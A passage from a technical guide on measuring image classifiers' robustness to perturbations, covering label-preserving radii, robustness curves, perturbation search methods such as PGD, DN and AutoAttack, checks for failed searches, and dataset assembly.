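People's judgements of perturbed images contradict this estimate. Half the smallest distance is 0.44 for MNIST, but people relabelled a fifth of Tramèr and colleagues' images at 0.3. For CIFAR-10 it is 34/255, but images were already ambiguous at 16/255. The estimate is too large because a dataset contains only a sample of the possible images. A five outside the dataset may be much closer to a particular three than any five in it.

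For the same reason, the smallest distance falls as a dataset grows. In l_2 norm, it is 3.61 for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that Risse and colleagues used. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, by Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, reports 2.75 for the full training set.

Labelling mistakes cause the opposite problem. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicate images with different labels among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet. A single such pair reduces the smallest distance to 0, so the tester has to remove these duplicates first.

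### The tighter bound R*

Kienitz and colleagues allow for some of the missing images by measuring the distance to mixtures of existing ones. They calculate their bound, R*, in l_2 norm:

1. Take an input and find its d nearest neighbours in one other class, where d is the number of features (3,072 for CIFAR-10).
2. Form the convex hull of these neighbours. This is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1.
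3. Find the point in the hull that is closest to the input, and record its distance.
4. Repeat this for every other class and every input. R* is the smallest distance recorded.

For example, suppose a class A input is at (0, 0) and its two nearest class B neighbours are at (2.4, 1) and (−2.4, 1). Each neighbour is 2.6 away, and half that distance is 1.3. The point midway between the neighbours, (0, 1), is only 1 away, so a perturbation of size 1 can turn the input into an even mixture of two class B inputs.

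The results for four datasets were:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, R | Half of R | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.577 | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.751 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.599 | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 2.398 | 1.199 | 1.654 |

Kienitz and colleagues report that R* is below half of R for common image benchmarks, but in these figures that holds only for SVHN and CIFAR-10. For the other two, half of R is lower and therefore the safer limit. The SVHN values are also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives R* as 0.525 and half of R as 1.003.

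A mixture of class B images isn't necessarily a class B image. In CIFAR-10, 132 of the closest hull points were less than half of R from their image. Kienitz and colleagues inspected several of them and found that most were strongly blurred copies of the original with no recognisable object. The perturbation had removed the old label without creating a new one, which is enough to make the test unfair.

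The usual l_2 radius for CIFAR-10, 0.5, is just below R*. The usual l_∞ radius, 8/255, allows perturbations of l_2 size up to 1.74, three times R*. The l_∞ radius would have to be below 2.7/255 to keep every perturbation within R*. R* comes from the single worst image and the single worst direction, so most labels may still be correct at 8/255.

### Different limits for different inputs

The distance from an example to the nearest example of another class varies widely within a dataset. Some traffic signs are 0.07 from the nearest sign of another class, and others are 0.62 away. A radius small enough for the sign closest to another class is much smaller than the most isolated sign allows, but a radius suited to a typical sign may change the labels of signs that are close to another class.

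*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each training image its own radius. Images with a small radius were visually confusing, while those with a large one clearly belonged to one class. Some CIFAR-10 images near a boundary had an image of a different class within the usual radius of 8/255.

A tester could limit each perturbation to a fixed share, such as a quarter, of the input's distance to another class. More labels would remain correct, but the perturbed dataset would no longer represent a shift in which every record can move equally far, and the results would be hard to compare with published ones.

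The limit also depends on direction. In high dimensions, most directions don't lead toward another class, so one large perturbation can preserve the label while another of the same size changes it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip altered separately by noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation. Each version differs from the original by 240/255 in l_∞ norm and still shows a rose hip. After a fourth change of the same size, the photograph shows something else.

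They propose a measure called projected displacement. A direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. For an unsafe direction u of length 1, let g be the distance from x to the point where the class changes. The projected displacement of a perturbation δ is then

PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of [ max(0, δ·u) / g(x, u) ]

The product δ·u is the distance δ moves the input along u. The formula divides this distance by the distance to the class change and takes the largest ratio. If that ratio is at most 1, the true label can't have changed.

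Nobody knows the true class regions, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate them using 50 representative training images from each of the other classes. They treat the direction toward each image as unsafe and set g to half the distance to that image. A value of at most 1 then means that the perturbed input is at least as close to its original as to any of the chosen images.

Suppose the only chosen class B image for (3, 1) lies at (0, −3), which is 5 units away, so g is 2.5. The perturbation (−1.5, −2) points directly at that image and has a projected displacement of 2.5/2.5 = 1. The perturbation (2, −1.5) is perpendicular to that direction and has a projected displacement of 0. Both have an l_2 size of 2.5 and an l_∞ size of 2.

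Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on ImageNet by applying 30 types of corruption, at five severities, to 5,000 photographs. They used the differences between photographs of different classes as label-changing perturbations. Many corruptions were as large in l_∞ norm as these differences, so any l_∞ radius that excluded the label changes also excluded many harmless corruptions. A limit on projected displacement could exclude the label changes and still admit most corruptions. DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity, did about as well, but projected displacement needs no such training.

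The test was fairly easy, since replacing a whole photograph is much cruder than the subtle changes that misled people at 8/255. Severe weather and strong changes in brightness or contrast also scored high on the measure. Muthukumar and colleagues reply that these changes remove most of the useful information from an image, but a tester who cares about fog would lose part of the shift they want to study.

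Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six robust ImageNet networks at an l_∞ radius of 16/255, after cutting back each perturbation to limit its projected displacement. Accuracy rose for all six. The best network went from 25% to 32%, and the worst went from 4% to 17%, overtaking one of the others. Some of this gain may come from a weaker search, because the researchers adjusted finished perturbations and didn't search again within the new limit.

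Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Why one radius gives a fragile comparison

Even when the labels hold, a single radius can mislead a tester who compares models. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* proposed plotting the result against the radius instead. Risse and colleagues did this for five CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. Their accuracies at three common l_∞ radii were:

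| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| on perturbed images | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| for wide margins, on perturbed images | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| for wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The network trained on perturbed images is the best of the five at 1/255, but at 8/255 it beats only the ordinary one. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius on the first list and the other is better at every radius on the second. They checked 22 conference papers on robustness from 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported a single radius.

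Robustness curves can cross because of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* gives the example of two linear classifiers, one that averages many weak features and one that relies on a single strong but less accurate feature. The averaging classifier does better on unperturbed data, but a small l_∞ perturbation can shift all of its features at once. Training can also tailor a model to one radius. Two of Risse and colleagues' curves, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, changed slope near the radius used in training, which they interpret as a possible sign of overfitting.

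The problem isn't specific to perturbations aimed at a boundary. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added random noise to MNIST digits at ten levels, increasing its standard deviation by 0.08 each time. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to help with distribution shift. For each method, they then selected the three models that did best at level 4. The figures for three methods, all with the same small network, show how quickly the order can change:

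| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind it at level 6. In the worst case, the accuracy of a larger network trained with another method fell from 64.6% at level 4 to 32.1% at level 5. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 images altered to look like photographs taken in poor light. They suggest that some networks rely on small local details, which predict the class well until the noise is strong enough to destroy them.

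### A procedure for sweeping the radius

A tester can deal with both the label limit and crossing curves by measuring at many radii:

1. Remove duplicates and obvious labelling mistakes, then calculate half the smallest distance between classes. For l_2, calculate R* as well and take the lower figure as a provisional upper limit.
2. Choose evenly spaced radii from 0 to this limit, and add any customary radius that other researchers have used.
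3. Perturb the test set at every radius and record each model's accuracy.
4. At each radius, draw a random sample of perturbed inputs and ask people what they show, with "unclear" as a possible answer. Include inputs that the models got right, and hide the old labels and the models' answers.
5. Lower the upper limit to the largest radius at which the share of lost labels is acceptable.
6. Report the whole curve up to that limit, together with the share of lost labels at each radius.

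Step 4 requires human inspection because a size limit always leaves some risk of label errors. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) notes that the only alternative is to use changes that can't alter the class, which is very restrictive. For patient records, a doctor would have to do the inspection. Even if none of 100 sampled inputs loses its label, the true share of lost labels could still be about 3%.

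If the search targets the model under test, the model's true accuracy can't rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. If the measured accuracy rises, the search missed some errors.

The following accuracies are invented. Two models classify the same 1,000 colour images, which the tester has perturbed against a third model. The smallest l_∞ distance between classes is 24/255, so the provisional limit is half that, 12/255. People inspected 100 images at each radius.

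| Radius | Model 1 | Model 2 | Labels lost in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% | 0 |
| 2/255 | 90% | 85% | 0 |
| 4/255 | 82% | 80% | 0 |
| 6/255 | 68% | 74% | 1 |
| 8/255 | 50% | 66% | 3 |
| 10/255 | 31% | 57% | 9 |
| 12/255 | 16% | 47% | 21 |

The tester accepts up to 3 lost labels in 100, so the final limit is 8/255. The two models' curves cross at about 4.5/255, so a tester who used only 2/255 would have chosen model 1, and one who used only 8/255 would have chosen model 2. At 4/255, the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

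Lost labels can't easily explain the gap at 8/255. Each lost label can narrow the gap by at most two answers, which happens when the old label makes model 2 look right and model 1 look wrong but the reverse is true. If 3% of the labels are lost, the gap could shrink from 16 points to no less than 10.

Averaging each curve into one number hides the radius at which the curves cross and makes the result depend on the largest radius included. Between 0 and 8/255 the models average 78% and 79%, so they look about equally good. Between 0 and 12/255 they average 63% and 72%, but much of model 2's advantage comes from radii at which the labels are no longer reliable. Model 1 is better if inputs are expected to move by less than about 4.5/255, and model 2 is better if they are expected to move further.

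## How the perturbation method changes the result

Two tests with the same test set, norm and radius can give very different results if they perturb the inputs differently. A random perturbation usually misses a boundary that a gradient search finds easily. A badly configured gradient search can also miss it, which makes the model look more stable than it is.

### Random and aimed directions

For a linear score, the best l_2 perturbation points directly opposite the weight vector. A random perturbation of the same length changes the score by the same amount times the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations. With d features, this cosine averages 0 and is typically about 1/√d in size, because a random perturbation spreads its length over d perpendicular directions and only one of them affects the score. A random perturbation therefore has to be about √d times as long to change the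 score by a similar amount, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a 224×224 ImageNet image.

Even at that length most random perturbations don't cross the boundary. Half of them raise the score, and many of the others lower it too little. For a linear classifier with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, the chances are:

| Length of the random perturbation, as a multiple of the boundary distance | Chance of crossing |
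|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 55 | 16% |
| 100 | 29% |

In the two-feature example from the introduction, a random perturbation 1.25 times as long as the distance to the boundary had a 20% chance of crossing it.

The gap is similar under l_∞. At radius ε, worst-case signs lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, while random signs typically change it by ε‖w‖₂. For CIFAR-10, the worst-case change is 55 times the typical random change if all the weights have the same absolute value, and about 44 times if the weights are normally distributed.

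### From errors under noise to boundary distance

Since this gap is predictable for a linear score, a tester can calculate the boundary distance from the error rate under random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, do this for Gaussian noise, which adds to each feature an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The argument has four steps:

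1. Only the part of the noise that lies along the shortest route to the boundary affects a linear score.
2. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many features there are.
3. The noise causes an error when that part exceeds the boundary distance. The probability of this is Φ(−distance/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.
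4. Solving for the distance gives

boundary distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

If Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow the same formula. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within an l_2 distance of 1. They tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to fool the network being trained. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its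 boundary was further away than the formula predicts.

Individual images can deviate more. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified one photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, which the network classified as "indri", a kind of lemur.

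Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If a share μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half are within 0.23 of an error. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the original image to the nearest error.

Improving a model on random tests tends to improve it on aimed tests, and vice versa, but the effects differ in size. Training on noisy images increased the noise a network could tolerate more than adversarial training did, while adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance to the decision boundary.

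### Directional perturbation risk

Rossolini studied the opposite problem. Once a method has moved an input across the boundary, how often do random perturbations in roughly the same direction also cause errors? The answer is the directional perturbation risk, which a tester can estimate as follows:

1. Take the perturbation δ that the method found and scale it to an l_2 length of 1. Call the result v.
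2. Draw Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and add κv to it.
3. Scale the sum, ξ, to the same l_p size as δ, add it to the original input and check the prediction.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of errors estimates the risk.

As a formula,

R(x; v, κ) = Pr over ξ from N(κv, I) of [ the classifier is wrong at x + ‖δ‖_p · ξ/‖ξ‖_p ]

The number κ determines how closely the random perturbations match the original perturbation δ. At κ = 0 they don't depend on δ, and the result is the ordinary perturbation risk. As κ grows, they approach δ. Their average cosine with v is about κ/√(d + κ²).

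Rossolini uses κ = d^(1/4) as a reference value, which is about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. This value is only a convenient point of comparison. For ImageNet it gives a cosine of 0.05, or an angle of about 87 degrees, so the perturbations are still almost perpendicular to v. But in a linear model under l_2, if v were the best direction, they would change the score about 20 times as much as a typical random perturbation. To check the choice, Rossolini ranked images by their risk at various values of κ. At the reference value the ranking still resembled the one under uniform noise, but it changed quickly as κ rose further.

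The main experiment used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four pretrained networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, WideResNet-101 and ViT-B. Each risk estimate used 256 random perturbations, which is too few to measure small risks for a single image. If the true risk were 1%, the 256 perturbations would produce no errors about 8% of the time. The average over 2,000 images is much more precise.

Rossolini compared FGSM and PGD with two methods that smooth the search. MI-FGSM keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, and PGN adds noise and favours flat regions of the loss. The study also introduced the directional noisy attack (DN). At each step, DN draws ten noisy versions of the current perturbation, all of the same size and with κ = 100. It averages the loss gradients at these ten points and takes a step along the average. Ten steps of DN require 100 gradients per image, compared with 20 for 20-step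 PGD and one for FGSM.

The results for ResNet-50 at an l_∞ radius of 8/255 were:

| Method | Crossing rate | Average risk at the reference κ | κ at which the average risk reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.031 | 165 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 0.036 | 135 |
| PGN | 100% | 0.080 | 52 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 0.118 | 37 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 0.144 | 33 |
| DN | 99.5% | 0.178 | 26 |

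PGD with 20 steps crosses the boundary for every image, but only 3% of the random perturbations near its directions cause errors. FGSM fails to cross the boundary for 9% of the images, but its risk, the share of nearby random perturbations that cause errors, is almost five times as high. DN has a high crossing rate and the highest risk. Across the four networks, two norms and two radii, DN had the highest average risk in 14 of 16 settings, tied with FGSM in one and trailed it by 0.001 in the other.

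### Why the strongest method can be the least representative

A maximum-loss method selects the point with the highest loss it finds, however small the region around it. In the running example, the l_2 perturbations of length 2 that cross the boundary all lie within 37 degrees of the straight route, and the lowest score among them is −2. Suppose the classifier also has a flaw in another direction, where the score drops to −10 within a wedge 2 degrees wide. A search that finds a point in the wedge will keep it because its loss is higher. FGSM's single l_2 step instead follows the gradient at the starting point, which leads along the straight route.

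If we then rotate each perturbation by a random angle of up to 20 degrees in either direction, the one on the straight route still crosses the decision boundary every time, but the one in the wedge causes an error only 5% of the time.

Rossolini interprets PGD's results similarly. PGD recalculates the gradient at every step, so it can follow small bends in the loss to a narrow pocket of errors that random noise around that direction mostly misses. DN averages gradients over a neighbourhood, so bends that appear at only a few of its points tend to cancel out. For CIFAR-10, Rossolini varied κ, which sets how tightly DN's samples follow the current direction. On a ResNet-32 at 8/255, raising κ during the search from 10 to 100 increased the crossing rate from 93% to 99.9% but lowered the average risk from 0.13 to 0.097.

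The l_2 and l_∞ results aren't directly comparable, because the study used l_2 radii of 1 and 2, while an l_∞ radius of 8/255 allows an l_2 length of up to 12.2 by the √d rule. The random perturbations in the l_∞ tests are also shorter than the ones the methods produce. When Gaussian noise is scaled so that its largest entry is 8/255, most of its entries are far smaller, and its l_2 length on an ImageNet image is only about 2.6. An FGSM perturbation with the same l_∞ size is nearly five times as long, so part of the gap between crossing rate and risk comes from this difference in length.

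The l_2 tests avoid this problem because the random perturbations have the same length as the original. At radius 2 on ResNet-50, 20-step PGD had a crossing rate of 100% and a risk of 0.069, FGSM had 88% and 0.200, and DN had 97% and 0.266. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the shorter noise.

Images can differ widely in risk even when the average is 0.2. At κ = 5, the images with a risk close to 1 were mostly those the network had classified with low confidence, and confident predictions rarely changed. Many confident predictions became risky only when κ was about 50 or more. A developer worried about random noise can therefore start with the least confident predictions, although confidence doesn't reliably predict which images a strong search can move across the boundary.

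### The number of directions that lead across

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the crossing region differently, by counting the mutually perpendicular directions that reach it. They started with 100 CIFAR-10 images that both an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest l_2 perturbation that crosses the boundary, then repeatedly searched for the smallest crossing perturbation perpendicular to all the previous ones.

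In a two-class linear model, an exact search of this kind would find only one direction, because moving perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary doesn't change the score. With ten linear classes, it could find at most nine. In both networks, the search found 50 directions for every image, which was the limit Paiton and colleagues had set. The true dimension of the region is therefore unknown, but it is at least 50.

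The networks differ in how far an image has to move along these directions before they misclassify it. The table gives their accuracy at each perturbation size. With no perturbation, the ordinary network is 95% accurate and the adversarially trained one 91%.

| l_2 size | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
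|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

With perturbations of size 0.5, all 100 images cross the ordinary network's boundary in each of the first ten directions. In the adversarially trained network, about 28% cross in the first direction and 4% in the tenth. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary farther from the images and leaves far fewer directions in which a small perturbation can reach it. It also flattens the boundary. A larger network gave similar results, and the training method mattered more than the architecture.

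Paiton and colleagues then drew random directions within the space spanned by those they had found. The boundary was usually close in these directions too, which counts against the idea that errors sit in isolated pockets. But they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, which could be up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network. The distances therefore describe only the directions in which a valid image reaches the boundary.

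These results are consistent with the low risks that Rossolini found. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation has only about 13% of its length inside a given 50-dimensional space, so it needs a total length of about 2 to move an image 0.25 within that space. A targeted search can therefore find crossings in many directions even when random perturbations rarely cross the boundary.

Older estimates of the dimension are less reliable. Some researchers constructed perpendicular perturbations and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, which changes the perturbations' directions. Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no two of the clipped perturbations were still perpendicular.

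### Searches that miss the boundary

A search can also miss errors that are close to the input. This makes the model look stable, and the accuracy figure alone does not show that the search missed them.

One cause is an uninformative gradient. Suppose the classifier in the running example rounds both features to whole numbers before it calculates the score. A tiny change to the input (3, 1) then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. The classifier still makes errors, since the perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) leads to (1.8, −0.6), which rounds to (2, −1) and scores −3. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as a way for a defence to look strong without removing the weakness. It can arise by accident. According to *Auto-ART*, even TRADES, a well-established robust training method, produces it under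 some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

Too few steps have a similar effect. In Rossolini's l_2 tests on ViT-B, five-step PGD moved 55.0% of images across the boundary at radius 1 and 55.5% at radius 2, while 20-step PGD moved 87% and 91%. The step size was 0.25, so a five-step search that starts at the original image can travel at most 1.25, well short of the edge of the larger ball. This probably explains why doubling the radius made almost no difference with five steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a milder case. The researchers cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time and acknowledged that the search would miss some borderline images.

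A search that starts from only one point can also miss perturbations that change the network's prediction. Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with a published accuracy of 52.4% under perturbation. A standard group of searches lowered the measured accuracy to 18.5%, and running one of those searches from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

### AutoAttack

That standard group is AutoAttack, which combines four searches so that one can succeed where another fails. It runs them in sequence and passes on only the inputs that none of the earlier searches has moved across the boundary:

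1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same search with a loss based on the margin. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by 10 has no effect.
3. FAB, the minimum-norm method that moves along the boundary.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses the model's scores but no gradients.

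*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a version of AutoAttack in which the second and third searches are targeted, meaning they aim at specific wrong classes. The tester doesn't have to choose a step size or any other setting, which removes one common source of error. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, accuracy fell below the published figure for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

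RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when they classify, and models that run an optimisation procedure for every input. AutoAttack may overestimate the accuracy of such models, so the tester has to design a search for each one. For the rounding classifier, for example, the search could calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding.

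### Benchmarks of perturbation methods

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based methods. Each could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The benchmark first combines all the methods by keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. It then scores each method by how close its curve of accuracy against radius comes to the combined curve:

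score = (A₀ − A_method) / (A₀ − A_combined)

A_method and A_combined are the areas under the two curves, up to the radius at which the combined accuracy reaches zero. A₀ is what the area would be if accuracy never fell. In the five-input example, suppose the combined methods find the true distances of 0.6, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. Then A₀ is 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 and A_combined is 1.08. A method that finds 1.2 instead of 0.8 for one input has an area of 1.16, so its score is 0.76/0.84, or about 90%.

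On CIFAR-10 under l_∞, a targeted version of AutoAttack's adaptive PGD scored highest, at 97.6%. The single-step FGSM scored 62.9%, among the five worst, and DeepFool scored 46.8%. FGSM's poor result here is compatible with its good result in Rossolini's study, because this test measures how small a perturbation the method can find that crosses the decision boundary, while Rossolini's measures how many nearby perturbations also cause errors.

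The result also depended on the software. Under l_1, the original code for adaptive PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in another library scored 26%. That version restarted five times by default and used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller radii. Restarts can therefore make a search worse when the total number of passes is fixed. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made the methods crash.

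No method scored 100%, which is a reason to combine several. Scionis and colleagues used 17 networks to choose combinations of minimum-norm methods, then tested those combinations on 13 other networks. With up to 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under l_1, on 12 under l_2 and on 10 under l_∞.

The differences were often small. Under l_∞, both approaches scored above 98% on all 13 networks. The comparison may slightly favour the new combinations. AutoAttack works at one radius at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten radii and drew straight lines between the results, which can overstate the area under its curve. The combined curve that sets the 100% mark also comes from the same pool of methods as the new combinations.

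More importantly, AutoAttack gives an accuracy figure but doesn't show how much a better search could lower it. A combination of minimum-norm methods comes with a score that compares the combination with the whole pool of attacks, though this is still only a relative measure.

### Checks for a failed search

A tester can detect many failures without knowing the true boundary distances:

- **Remove the limit on the radius.** If the ball contains every valid image, some image in it belongs to another class, so the crossing rate should reach 100%. In Cinà and colleagues' l_2 tests on CIFAR-10, one library's version of DeepFool reached only 85%, and a method called BB reached 38%.
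- **Add steps and starting points.** If the number of errors keeps rising, the search hadn't finished.
- **Run a search that doesn't use gradients.** Such a search has less information, so it shouldn't find many errors that the gradient searches missed. AutoAttack displays a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. For the network that fell from 52.4% to 18.5%, Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop.
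- **Compare the search with random noise.** Ford and colleagues found that accuracy on noisy images can separate real improvements in robustness from defences that only make the gradients vanish.

The theorem about noisy copies makes the last check more exact. The tester adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, records the error rate μ, and runs the search from each noisy copy. By the theorem, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. If 1% of the copies are errors at σ = 0.1, the true median distance is at most about 0.23, so a search that finds a median of 0.5 has missed closer errors. The tester needs enough copies to estimate μ well. With 1,000 copies and 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts the limit on the median between 0.21 and 0.26.

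### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error anywhere within the radius? | AutoAttack, with extra searches if a check fails | A missed error makes the model look too stable |
| How far is each input from the boundary? | Several minimum-norm methods, keeping the smallest crossing | The estimated distance can be too large but not too small |
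| How often does random noise of this size cause errors? | Random perturbations | A few hundred samples can't measure rare errors |
| Do nearby perturbations also cause errors? | DN or FGSM, followed by the directional risk at a low κ | The answer depends on κ and on the norm |

A tester who wants the optimal transport bound on the error under shift needs the strongest search available, so FGSM is a poor choice. FGSM is more useful for finding directions in which many different perturbations cause errors, especially when the tester lacks the compute for DN's 100 gradients per image.

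A tester who expects conditions to change but doesn't expect an attacker can test the model with both random and boundary-directed perturbations at the same radius and report both error rates. If random perturbations also cause many errors, the model has a problem that doesn't depend on perturbations being directed at its boundary.

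## Assembling the dataset and measuring on it

After choosing a norm, a radius and a search method, the tester still has to decide which inputs to perturb, which reference model's decision boundary to move them toward, what to do with those that don't cross it, and how to store the results. Some of these decisions greatly change the reported accuracy.

### Which inputs to include

In the five-input example, the classifier starts with one input wrong and four right, and an l_2 radius of 1 lets two of the four cross the boundary. The same perturbations can give three different accuracies:

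| Inputs in the dataset | Number | Accuracy of the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| all | 5 | 40% |
| only those it classified correctly at the start | 4 | 50% |
| only those that crossed | 2 | 0% |

A tester who wants to compare the result with ordinary test accuracy, or to use the optimal transport bound, needs all five inputs. The tester should leave the input that the model already misclassified unperturbed, because a minimum-norm search looks for any change of prediction and could push that input into its true class, raising the accuracy.

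Testing only on inputs the model classifies correctly separates the effect of the perturbations from the mistakes the model was already making. Accuracy on the perturbed inputs is then 1 minus the crossing rate. But this is a poor way to compare models, because each model is tested on a different set of inputs, and a weak model that gets only the easy ones right can look stable. The tester can use only inputs that every model gets right, although this leaves out the harder ones.

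Dropping the inputs that didn't cross the reference model's boundary does the most harm. The remaining inputs lie near that boundary, and their class proportions often differ from those of the original test set. A larger share of them may also have doubtful labels. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar selection for text, removing the examples that simple classifiers labeled correctly from a language model's internal representations. Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples.

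It is better to keep every input and flag the ones that crossed, because another tester can then recompute any row of the table.

The share of perturbed inputs can also vary. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) mixes perturbed and original images in ten proportions, up to a fully perturbed set. A mixture suits a shift that affects only part of the data, such as one faulty scanner among several.

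### Valid ranges and rounding

Minimum-norm methods stop just past the boundary, so rounding an image to the values its file can store can undo the crossing. The complete procedure described earlier moved (3, 1) to about (2.0388, −0.2816), where the margin is −0.01. If the file keeps two decimal places, the stored input is (2.04, −0.28), where the margin is exactly 0, so it no longer counts as crossed.

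For a linear score, the tester can work out how much room to leave. Rounding to steps of width Δ moves each feature by at most Δ/2, so it changes the margin by at most

Δ × ‖w‖₁ / 2

Here rounding can change the margin by at most 0.01 × 7/2 = 0.035, so a target margin of −0.04 stays negative after any rounding. For a network, the l_1 norm of the margin's gradient gives a rough estimate of this maximum change.

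Rounding affects small perturbations most. If a perturbation of l_2 size 0.1 is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.46 of a step, and rounding removes the whole perturbation. In Paiton and colleagues' experiment, perturbations of that size moved nearly half of the images across the ordinary network's boundary. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding keeps the larger changes and removes the rest.

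*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner method, notes that rounding pixel values to whole steps rarely matters for FGSM when each pixel changes by 10% of its range. Carlini–Wagner perturbations are much smaller, so the paper reports success rates only after rounding. If a perturbation no longer works after rounding, a greedy search tries to repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

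Rounding also changes a perturbation's l_2 size. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) rescales each step until the rounded image has the intended size. Under l_∞, rounding can't move a value outside the ball if the radius is a whole number of quantization steps. Zhang and colleagues add that some researchers truncate toward zero instead of rounding, which darkens the changed pixels by up to a full quantization step.

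The safe order is to clip the values to their valid range, round them, save the file in a lossless format (not JPEG), reload it, and only then calculate the size and the margin. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, saving CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at quality 75 changed 21.7% of four networks' predictions without any search.

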